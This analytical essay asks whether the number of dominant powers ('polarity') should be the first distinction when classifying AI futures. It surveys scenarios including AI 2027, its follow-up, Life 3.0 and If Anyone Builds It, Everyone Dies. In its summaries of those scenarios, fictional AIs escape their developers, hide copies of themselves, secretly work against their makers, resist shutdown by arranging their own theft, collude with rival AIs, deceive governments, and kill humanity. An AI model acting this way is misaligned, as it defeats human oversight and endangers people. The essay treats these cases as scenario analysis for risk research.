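Some writers think attackers would eventually win even over long distances. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, lists dangers that might destroy a whole galaxy, including self-replicating machines and a bubble of vacuum decay. With enough independent civilisations, one would almost inevitably cause such a disaster. If a million civilisations each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing one, the chance that none did so within a million years would be about 1 in 22,000.

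JordanStone concludes that only an extremely widespread and effective system of government could prevent this. AI enforcers on every ship might provide one, forming the kind of singleton that relies on its parts being built alike. But nobody knows whether vacuum decay can be triggered, and defenders might be able to contain self-replicating machines. A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* adds that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light might get too far apart for one disaster to reach them all.

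The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that space settlers would grow so different from one another, and be so hard to police, that they would live in constant fear of war. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this argument largely flawed and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a good future in space. The dispute matters for polarity because, if one power can destroy all the others, long-term survival may require something close to a singleton.

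### Other civilisations

Even a singleton that controlled everything humanity had settled might not be alone. In 2021 Hanson and three co-authors published a model of "grabby" aliens, civilisations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and stop new civilisations from arising there. The model is meant to explain why we seem to have appeared so early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so if intelligent life depends on several unlikely steps, most of it should arise much later than we did. But if grabby civilisations are going to fill the universe, any species that evolves independently has to do so before they arrive.

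Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. They expect each civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and think we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We wouldn't see most of these civilisations yet, because they expand so fast that they arrive not long after their light.

On these figures, a singleton on Earth could determine the polarity of its own region for hundreds of millions of years, until independent aliens came within reach. If defence between galaxies is as easy as it seems, the border might then stay roughly where the two civilisations met.

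The prospect of meeting aliens gives humanity a reason to expand, but little reason to hurry. If the meeting is a billion years away, starting 1,000 years later would reduce the volume we could otherwise claim by at most about three millionths. A government could therefore spend centuries negotiating with its rivals on Earth and lose almost nothing to aliens.

Sandberg calculates where to send probes if other civilisations are also expanding. Nearby regions are probably unclaimed but contain relatively little, and others will probably claim very distant ones before we arrive. Most of what we could claim lies in between, at a distance that depends on how often civilisations arise.

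Nobody knows how often that is, and the grabby-aliens estimate relies heavily on one case, our own. If intelligent life needs only one or two unlikely steps and can't arise around the longest-lived stars, we may not be early at all. Armstrong and Sandberg make the lack of visible aliens more puzzling by showing that civilisations from millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach us. One possible explanation is that no civilisations are close enough to matter. A singleton on Earth could then determine polarity everywhere it could ever reach, out to about 15 billion light years, until the expansion of the universe divided that region.

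## How well-known AI scenarios end

In most published scenarios about advanced AI, it is settled who is in charge before the first ships leave the solar system. In some, one project pulls ahead of the rest. In others, the rivals make a deal or keep competing. Each outcome depends mainly on one assumption, and changing that assumption would often change how many powers remain.

### One project outruns everyone

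The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omegas, a secret team inside a technology company. Their AI, Prometheus, is very good at designing AI systems and quickly improves itself. It earns money from small online jobs, then from animated films, then from a string of seemingly unrelated companies. The Omegas use the profits to build trusted news channels and to support politicians who shrink national governments and armies. By the end, an alliance that the Omegas control has taken over most of what states used to do.

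The story begins with about 200 states and ends with one power, without a war. The takeover works only because no other project comes close to catching up and nobody traces the companies to their owners. Prometheus also has to stay obedient, which the Omegas try to ensure by keeping it off the internet.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it and hides copies of itself on other computers. It releases a disease that causes cancer, and people who need AI to find treatments give it more computers and robots. Sable later becomes far more intelligent, and everybody dies. Several companies are building advanced AI when the story begins, but none has a system that could stop Sable once it escapes. If another company had released an equally capable AI a month earlier, Sable might have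 had to fight it or bargain with it.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an argument that includes a forecast. Aschenbrenner expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence soon afterwards, and an American government project that would bring the leading companies together by 2027 or 2028. With a safe lead over China, the United States and its allies could offer other countries a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves. This would be a unipolar world but not necessarily a singleton.

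Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on a short lead being decisive and on American companies protecting their secrets, which he thought they were doing badly. The government project he predicted had not formed by December 2026, and the leading American companies were still competing with one another, but the period in which he expected it to form has not ended.

### Rivals that make a deal

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues 2025), the best-known recent scenario, gets to a single power by merger. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By September 2027 a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, partly because Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company and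 government representatives must decide whether to keep using it, and the scenario has an ending for each choice.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. By 2028 each government is taking advice from a misaligned AI that warns it about the other side's weapons, and both countries build armies of drones and robots.

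In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace agreement in 2029. Both countries will replace their AIs with a single new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help America and China flourish but actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs' goals. Consensus-1 "has no rival", and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Agent-5 may not have needed to compromise. Its copies experience a century in the first half of 2028, and at that speed the three-month lead OpenBrain held the previous November would be worth about 50 years. Kokotajlo once argued that a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world in the industrial era. In the scenario, the two AIs compromise because they don't want to fight each other. If Agent-5 had fought and won, the scenario would have ended with the same number of powers.

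In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds more transparent models, and loses its lead as a result. To compensate, the president forces the trailing American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By April 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, while China has a misaligned one, DeepCent-2, that Chinese leaders trust.

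In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it cares nothing for China. The two AIs divide the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4 because its side is stronger. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. As in the race ending, they design an AI called Consensus-1, but here it enforces their treaty and both AIs keep their own goals. The White House knows the real terms, while China's leaders think they have signed an ordinary peace treaty. In 2030 the AIs help protesters bring down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

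It is hard to say how many powers this leaves. Earth has one government, space has two owners, and Consensus-1 stands above both owners because its duty to the treaty outranks any later order. But Consensus-1 decides only who owns each star, not what the owner does there, so it does not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

The slowdown ending also leaves open who controls the world government. In 2028, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AIs. *AI 2027* says the committee could plausibly give up this power to Congress and eventually the public, or keep it indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their introduction to a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, describe the scenario as ending in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which goes further than the text.

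In both endings, two AIs that do not trust each other must build a third that both can rely on. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that this is impossible today, but they expect it to become easy once somebody has learned how to align a superintelligence, because an AI that can be aligned to its makers' wishes can also be aligned to a treaty. To limit cheating, both sides would hand over control gradually, as in other proposals for merging AIs. They would do this by replacing their chips with ones that run only Consensus-1.

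### What the forecasters have revised

Kokotajlo and colleagues have changed the dates in their scenario more than the events. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Rodriguez and Cox report that by July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

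The number of leading companies has also changed. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*, starts with three American companies a month apart and DeepCent more than six months behind. This is closer to the real situation in late 2026. In a comment on the new story, Kokotajlo also admits that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

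In the follow-up, Agent-4 expects to be shut down and lets Chinese hackers steal it. It joins forces with the Chinese AI, then publishes its own weights so that any government with enough computers can run it. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it because they fear being left behind by the United States. Agent-4 gains control of weapons in many of these countries and gets terrorist groups to start making dangerous viruses.

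In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, three AIs negotiate after an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre. The Chinese AI gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3, an aligned American AI, gets 25 percent for the United States and its allies. A version of Consensus-1 enforces the agreement, and an American-led world government eventually takes over on Earth. Space has about 2.7 owners by the effective-number formula, but one reader of the scenario calls Consensus-1 "the Earth-ruling superintelligence" because its robotic police would stop anyone from taking more than their share.

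The two misaligned AIs get three quarters of space, a surprisingly large share given that they think they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world. Elara-3 agrees partly because it is cautious, but ordinary caution would not explain so large a concession. If the value of space rose with the square root of one's share, a 90 percent chance of getting all of it would be worth the same as a guaranteed 81 percent. Elara-3 must therefore be far more cautious than that, or care a great deal about the people who would die in a war. The three-way division depends on weak AIs being able to do terrible damage and on the strongest one being unwilling to risk it.

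### Stories that keep several powers

The AI Futures Project's next long scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes a deliberate attempt to keep power divided. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan as calling for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to develop AI slowly and safely.

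Under the agreement, each government regulates its own companies, and inspectors from each country check the other's data centres. Developers publish their research, which lets those behind catch up. In the mid-2030s, they all stop once their AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that it would be "terrible" for a monopoly or an oligopoly to control AI, and he expects slower progress and open research to prevent that.

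Hidden chips or unequal growth could still upset the balance. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to reach a dangerous superintelligence, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. The countries therefore limit growth and confine the fastest-growing industries to zones that everyone can inspect.

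Around 2040, governments give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and attempted coups, while people go on making ordinary policy. Alexander thinks each country may have given its AIs different values, and he expects the AIs to settle their differences by bargaining. If the AIs together made binding decisions that no government could overrule, they might form a singleton even though dozens of governments still existed.

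The story assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as usual. Its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that the companies would stay independent, because a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take them over. Such takeovers would leave fewer powers inside each country, though the balance between the United States and China might survive.

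In Andrew Critch's "production web" story, many automated companies remain separate powers without any treaty. No company conquers or absorbs the others, even after people have died out.

*A History of the Future*, a more cheerful multipolar story that the blogger L Rudolf L published in three parts, covers 2025 to 2040 and ends with no single company or country in control. Scott Alexander, in a note reproduced on the wiki page *L Rudolf L*, says it has an "extremely slow takeoff" and assumes that people solve alignment. A slow takeoff gives rivals time to catch up, and aligned AI doesn't escape and take over, so each assumption removes one common way for a story to end with a single power.

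| Story | Powers at the start | What settles it | Powers at the end | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0* | About 200 states and one secret project | The project takes over through business and politics | One | Nobody else catches up or finds out |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Many states and several AI companies | One AI escapes | One AI, no people | No other AI can oppose it |
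| *Situational Awareness* | The United States and China, with several American companies | An American project reaches superintelligence first | One dominant coalition | A short lead is decisive |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The United States and China | Their AIs merge | One AI, no people | Rival AIs can build a successor that both trust |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The United States and China | Their AIs divide space | One world government, two owners of space, one enforcer | OpenBrain solves alignment within months |
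| AI Futures Project, competing AIs | Four companies in two countries | Three AIs make a deal under threat of war | One world government, three owners of space, one enforcer | Weaker AIs can do terrible damage |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | The United States and China, with several companies | A verified slowdown, then a partial handover to AIs | Many governments, with AIs above them on some matters | Inspectors can catch cheats |
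| Production web | Many companies | Competition punishes any company that slows down | Many companies, no people | Companies cannot agree to slow down together |
| *A History of the Future* | The United States and China, with several companies | Nobody gets far enough ahead by 2040 | Several | Takeoff is slow and alignment works |

### The world or the form of the story

Of these nine endings, three clearly leave one power, two clearly leave several, and four depend on what counts as a single power. These numbers are not evidence of how likely a singleton is. The stories were selected from well-known and recent ones, and two were included because they stay multipolar. They are also not independent, since four of the endings come from the same group, and three of those use an AI called Consensus-1.

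Some of the pattern probably comes from the need to end a story somewhere. A takeover makes a natural ending because it can prevent any further change, whereas a balance of power might last one more year or a million. If several powers coexist for 10,000 years before one of them wins, a story that stops after ten years will describe a multipolar future, while one that continues until nothing more can change will describe a singleton. Rudolf's story stops in 2040, but its premises don't rule out a takeover in 2041.

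Writers may also move events earlier to give a scenario an ending. In *AI 2040*, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon after governments hand over control. Astral Codex Ten explains that this timing is "just for narrative flow" and that people should be willing to wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long. The plan itself doesn't require the story's dramatic final change. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gives each of its scenarios more than one ending, which makes it easier to see what the writers consider unsettled.

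A single agent is also easier to write about than a crowd. *AI 2027* mostly follows one American company and keeps its domestic competitors in the background until the government intervenes. At the end of the race branch, Consensus-1 has inherited goals from its American and Chinese predecessors, but *AI 2027* describes the transformed Earth only as Agent-4's idea of utopia and leaves out what the Chinese AI got from the compromise. Tegmark's book lists twelve possible futures, some with many powers, but the one he turned into a full story has a single ruler.

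Even a single character in these scenarios may consist of many agents. "Agent-4" is 300,000 copies of a model, which the story treats as one power because they share a memory and have the same goals. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks the shared memory, and the researchers discover what Agent-4 has been hiding when copies questioned separately tell contradictory lies. A writer who doubted that so many copies could stay united might have written about factions.

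How a scenario ends also depends on what its author wants from readers. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and a story in which one AI kills everybody makes the danger easy to grasp. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to take the race with China seriously. But not every warning ends with a single winner. Critch wanted to show that competition among many systems could be deadly, so his story needed many powers.

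Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed to predict accurately and weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, choosing what seemed most plausible at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control. The race ending is therefore the better guide to what they expected. They also call the slowdown ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic.

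The two endings of *AI 2027* branch at a single decision, which two committee members could reverse by switching sides. Comparing the endings comes close to testing what depends on that decision. The decision determines whether people survive, but in both endings the American and Chinese AIs settle their rivalry by designing a third AI. Since the same people wrote both endings, this similarity may reflect their view of AI bargaining more than how AIs would really bargain.

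The follow-up about competing AIs is a less clean test because it changes several things at once. It adds close American rivals, lets Agent-4 resist being shut down, and makes alignment easier, the government more competent and AI persuasion more important. It ends with three owners of space instead of two, but there is no way to know which change was responsible. Agent-4's escape seems to matter most, since the extra American companies merge before the final deal and Agent-4 is the additional party to it.

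Role-playing exercises are a little better as evidence than one writer's imagination, because the players make their own decisions. About 25 of them informed *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo finds the sudden crisis and grand treaty in the follow-up too fast and too optimistic, but takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have broken out. But the organisers design the situation the players start from, so agreement among the games may partly reflect that shared starting point.

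Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a plot has ten turning points and each has an 80 percent chance of going as described, the whole plot has about an 11 percent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Sable's route to power is unlikely, but they think many other routes lead to the same outcome. They compare this to playing chess against a much better player, where you can't predict the moves but can predict that you will lose. The comparison works well if one AI faces only people, but if several AIs of similar strength compete, nobody can predict the winner, and there might not be one.

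## Whether polarity should be the first distinction

Whether people live or die makes far more difference to most of these scenarios than whether one more power survives at the end. It is therefore unclear whether a scheme for sorting futures should start with polarity.

Five yes-or-no distinctions give the same 32 kinds of future in any order. But hardly anyone works through all 32, so the first distinction strongly affects which futures people think of as similar.

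### Five tests

A good first distinction should:

- separate futures that differ in what matters, such as whether people survive and are free
- apply clearly, so that informed people usually agree on where a future belongs
- stay fixed long enough to describe an era
- vary independently of the other distinctions, so that it adds information
- guide action, by showing what people should do differently in each case

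Polarity does badly on clarity, because experts disagree even about the present. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) says the world is entering a period of "unbalanced multipolarity", while Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* calls it a myth that today's world is anywhere near multipolar. They disagree even though anyone can look up the size of today's armies and economies, which nobody can do for 2100. Extreme cases are easier to classify, such as a planet run by one AI that has killed everybody (one power) or a planet with 200 well-armed states (several).

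A singleton or a set of permanent defences might keep polarity fixed for millions of years, but polarity could change several times during takeoff, the period that most AI forecasts cover. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, two rival countries are replaced by a single AI within about three years.

Polarity also depends on factors that a scheme might list separately, such as the speed of takeoff. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* distinguishes a fast takeoff from a concentrated one, in which one actor ends up far ahead of the others. Takeoff could be fast without being concentrated if many developers improved at the same pace. But a lead of a few months gives a larger advantage when progress is fast, so speed and concentration are related.

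Takahashi puts the question of one power or several near the end of a sequence of branches. It arises only if machines become autonomous and no technical limit stops them short of dominance. Even then, the answer may depend on whether designers can limit an AI's tendency to acquire resources. On this view, sorting futures by polarity first means starting with a result of earlier branches.

Polarity is more useful for guiding action, since governments can try to influence it through treaties, export controls and rules about publishing models. Pavel and colleagues call the centralization of AGI development "a crucial determinant" of geopolitical outcomes, but their scenarios include the same four outcomes whether development is centralized or not, so a president who knew only that development would be centralized wouldn't know whether to welcome it.

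### Why so many schemes start with it

One reason to sort futures by polarity first is that polarity determines whether to study one agent's goals or the interaction of many. When there are several powers, even someone who knew all their goals might not be able to predict what would happen, because two governments that both want peace can go to war out of mistrust.

Polarity also affects whether alignment has to succeed on the first try. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say the chance that a world with one AGI is safe is roughly the chance that this AGI is aligned. If it isn't, nobody gets another try. With many AIs, developers might learn from one failure before they build the next system. Alignment researchers in 2015 would probably have failed if they had needed to align a modern language model without having seen one. Developers later made progress by trial and error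 on weaker models.

But more attempts also mean more chances of disaster. Carlsmith points out that the more groups can build advanced AI, the more likely it is that at least one will be reckless or overconfident, even if most are careful. Alignment has to succeed once in a singleton, before the AI takes power, but it may have to keep succeeding in a multipolar world, although some failures there might be survivable.

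Property and trade might also work differently under a singleton. Shares in an AI company are valuable today because courts enforce the owner's rights and other people will buy them. A singleton could cancel all shares, so they would be worth only what it allowed. Anyone who buys AI shares hoping to be rich after takeoff is therefore assuming either that several powers will remain or that the singleton will respect existing property rights.

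This contrast is less sharp than it looks, because national governments can already confiscate property within their borders and mostly choose not to. A democratic world republic might protect property better than warring AI powers would. Whether property survives therefore depends on the kind of singleton as well as on whether there is one.

### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith's view that people could lose power to one AI or to many is also an objection to starting with polarity. Carlsmith compares people who have lost power to AI with chimpanzees today. No single person or institution rules the world, and human groups compete constantly, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. Having 300 countries instead of 200 would hardly improve their position.

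Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be precarious if nearly all of the most capable AI systems were seeking power in ways nobody intended and were also driving most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition depends on the number of systems. Carlsmith adds that the ways an AI might gain power, such as hacking, making money, persuading people and threatening them, matter in roughly the same way whether there is one such system or many.

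*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates the objection with a story. Two AGI systems announce that they are the new government. People who accept them fight a world war against people who don't, and the AGIs' side wins. The survivors live pleasantly, and many fall in love with AI companions. Once the AGIs have enough robots to run the economy alone, they use the living world, including people, as building material and fuel.

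Sorting futures by polarity first would group this story with one about two democracies at peace and separate it from one in which a single AGI did exactly the same thing.

The chimpanzee comparison has limits. Chimpanzees did nothing to shape human evolution, as Carlsmith notes, whereas people can control much of how they build AI. The number of human powers may also matter somewhat to chimpanzees. Some countries protect them better than others, so they may survive in one place after dying out in another, while a world government might save all of them or none. Polarity can therefore change how widely outcomes vary even when it doesn't change who is in charge.

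### A worked example

Suppose there are four possible worlds, all equally likely, with scores for how well they turn out:

| | Good | Bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Multipolar world | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 90 | 10 | 50 |

Someone who learns only that there will be a singleton should still expect a score of 50, but they should expect 90 if they learn only that the world will be good.

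Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, shows how much each distinction explains. The total is (50² + 50² + 30² + 30²) / 4, or 1,700. The good worlds average 40 points above the mean and the bad ones 40 below it, so the good-or-bad distinction accounts for 40², or 1,600, which is 94 percent of the total. Polarity accounts for none of it, because singletons and multipolar worlds have the same average. The other 6 percent comes from the combination of the two distinctions, since the difference between good and bad is 100 points in a singleton but only 60 in a multipolar world.

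The wider spread of the singleton's scores could still matter a lot. A cautious person who valued each world by the square root of its score would consider the singleton gamble as good as a guaranteed 25 and the multipolar gamble as good as a guaranteed 45. The spread also affects how much safety work achieves. Raising the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point adds 1 point to a singleton's expected score but only 0.6 to a multipolar world's.

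Other scores give very different results:

| Good singleton | Bad singleton | Good multipolar | Bad multipolar | Explained by polarity | Explained by good or bad | Explained only by the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 84% | 16% | 0% |

The second row might appeal to someone who expects competition to produce much the same result whatever the powers want. In the third, competition wastes most of what even well-meaning powers could achieve. Polarity is an excellent first distinction for someone who thinks, as in the last row, that absolute power is nearly always a disaster and that even a flawed balance of power is much better.

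Polarity could also matter by changing the odds that a world is good. If a singleton had a 10 percent chance of being good and a multipolar world had a 90 percent chance, the original scores would give expected scores of 10 and 74. Polarity would then explain 63 percent of the variance, and whether the world is good or bad would explain 98 percent. These shares overlap because polarity now helps predict whether the world is good.

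### Other candidates

Sorting futures into good and bad has an unfair advantage in this example because it is almost the same as sorting them by score. Forethought's *Better Futures* sorts by value in a more useful way. It separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, how good the future would be on average if we avoided that loss. Suppose the chance of surviving is 80 percent, and the average surviving future is 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is 8 percent of the maximum. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10 percent, while making surviving futures twice as good would raise it to 16 percent.

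This shows where there is most to gain but not how to gain it. **Whose goals the future serves** is a more practical question, because people can try to influence who controls AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests three ways to prevent autocracy after AGI: stop democracies from becoming autocratic, make it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI, and stop autocracies from dominating the world. Only the third is directly about polarity. The other two could change how billions of people live without changing the number of top-level powers. The weakness of sorting by goals is that rulers and AI systems can hide what they want.

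**Whether humans or AIs control events** is the distinction closest to Carlsmith's concern. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts' views into three groups. The first group expects whoever first has sufficiently advanced AI to overcome opponents' defences easily. The second expects people to lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose power. The third expects AI to replace many workers without transforming civilisation. Starting with polarity would split the people who fear extinction by whether they expect one AI or several to cause it, though the number makes little difference to their argument.

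But human control can still be terrible, as it would be under a dictator with an obedient AI army. It can also be hard to say who is in control. If a company's AI makes all the plans and its directors choose between them, the directors may have much less power than they think.

**The offence-defence balance** affects whether rivals can survive and whether the police can contain a dangerous AI, so it helps determine polarity. Its main problem as a first distinction is that one future can have many balances. Defence might be easy between galaxies and hard against engineered viruses, and the balance in cyberspace might change every year.

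**The speed of takeoff** has a stronger claim to be the first distinction. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that it underlies a huge range of disagreements, including whether the first country with AGI could dominate the others, whether AI could cause human extinction, and whether to slow AI down. Cotra measures it by how much physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics, would advance in each calendar year once AI can do all of the intellectual work of scientists. The unit is a year of progress at the pace of the last 20 years.

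On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then develops centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips and robots before progress speeds up that much, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all. A six-month lead would amount to 200 years of progress at the normal pace if physical technology advanced by 400 years each year, but only one year if it advanced at twice the normal pace.

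People could measure takeoff speed while there was still time to act, but it describes a transition that might last only a few years. A fast takeoff could lead to a world republic or a tyranny, either of which could last far longer.

| Possible first distinction | Does it separate good futures from bad? | Is it easy to apply? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of top-level powers | Only if it changes the odds or the average score | At the extremes | Possibly for millions of years |
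| Whose goals the future serves | Yes | No, because powers can hide their goals | Possibly for millions of years |
| Whether humans or AIs are in control | Partly, because people can be tyrants | Not when they share decisions | Possibly for millions of years |
| Offence-defence balance | Not by itself | No, it differs between weapons | Until technology changes |
| Speed of takeoff | Not by itself | Yes, once takeoff begins | Probably a few years |
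| Capacity to coordinate | Partly, because AIs could coordinate against people | No, it differs between problems | As long as agreements hold |

### Counting coordination instead of powers

Bostrom grouped all singletons together mainly because they can solve global coordination problems. If that ability is what matters, a scheme could sort futures by it directly, regardless of the number of powers.

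Assadi uses a distinction of this kind, between a future that people choose and an "evolutionary future", where competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, and nobody could have organised a worldwide decision to stop this.

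A world government is one of three things that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future. The others are strong coordination between separate powers and a strong advantage for defence. If such a future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

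Multiplying invented values of 70, 60 and 50 percent gives a minimum of 21 percent. The figure is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to prevent harmful competition. Someone who considered only polarity would see a 70 percent chance of no world government and miss the two other ways that people might still choose their future.

The online essay *On the emergence of history's reins* also argues that deliberate choice doesn't require a single chooser. Whoever steers the future must care about the long term, be able to foresee how new forces will develop, and coordinate well enough to act. Many groups with different preferences could meet these conditions, as could a liberal democracy with well-informed voters. Groups that share power may find it harder to agree and to predict one another, but a singleton could also fail if it were short-sighted or its parts worked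 against each other.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* applies similar reasoning to war. The risk of conflict between great powers might end because one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, or because several countries used superintelligent AI to negotiate a stable division of power. A scheme based on polarity would separate these worlds, which a scheme based on coordination would group together.

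Some people would go further and redefine a singleton as any world where competition doesn't cause drift towards outcomes that nobody wants. Coordination would then be a matter of degree, measurable by the share of the possible gain that the powers achieve. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, two states get a combined payoff of 20 if both hold back and 2 if both race, so the possible gain is 18. If their combined payoff averaged 14, they would be achieving 12 of that 18, or two thirds.

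Under this definition, a dozen independent governments that cooperated well would count as a singleton, which would make the word confusing. The measure also depends on whose gains it includes. The two AGIs that kill everyone in a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* coordinate very well with each other. Two dictators who agreed to return each other's refugees might also be coordinating well. Coordination capacity is therefore a better guide to whether the powers get what they want than to whether anyone else does.

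### Using polarity later, or more than once

Polarity could be more useful as a second distinction, after whether people keep control. It matters little in worlds where people have lost control to AIs that don't care about them. It matters much more where people are still in charge, because it affects whether they can escape a bad government and whether their governments might go to war with each other.

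*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) has no fixed first distinction. It lists six distinctions and chooses three for each type of crisis. One of the six is how concentrated access to an AI capability is, which is related to polarity but distinct from it. The paper uses this distinction for loss of control, biological threats and cyberattacks. For crises in which someone gains too much power, it instead uses whether anyone intended the outcome, whether the actor had legitimate authority, and whether AI acted without human approval. That choice is sensible, since access is presumably concentrated in most of those crises and so would do little to tell them apart.

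A scheme could also treat polarity as a path, recording whether there is one power or several at the start of takeoff, at the end of it and a century later. This gives eight paths. A singleton that forms by treaty after a century of peace would then be on a different path from one that an AI creates in a week. *Why do we need social singularity?* supports this general approach, arguing that AI futures should take the form of branching paths in which society and technology affect each other. However, the paper doesn't provide a full procedure for building such scenarios, and the number of paths grows quickly, reaching 1,024 if a scheme records polarity at ten dates.

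### The best reply for polarity

Defenders of polarity can reply that a first distinction doesn't need to predict how well things turn out. Doctors start with a diagnosis because they can make one early and it affects the treatment, even though sorting patients by whether they will recover would explain most of the differences in how long they live. Similarly, governments might be able to see whether one project is pulling ahead, and do something about it, long before anyone knows whether the future will be good.

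Defenders can also say that the chimpanzee comparison assumes control has already been lost, while the number of powers may affect whether people lose it. A rival government, for example, might expose a dangerous AI project. Carlsmith accepts that an AI seeking power might have to compete with other AIs, and also that having more developers makes some kind of failure more likely. Both could change the odds that people stay in control, and polarity explained most of the variance in the worked example once those odds differed greatly between worlds with one power and worlds with several.

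To win the argument this way, defenders would need evidence that the odds differ that much. It isn't yet clear even which way they differ. That depends partly on how many aligned AIs it would take to protect people.

The doctor comparison also supports starting with takeoff speed, which people could measure at least as early as polarity and which helps determine it. For a government deciding what to do in the next five years, takeoff speed is probably the better place to start. The case for starting with polarity is stronger for someone designing a constitution or treaty that should still work a century after takeoff ends, because its rules must depend on whether anyone can overrule the members.
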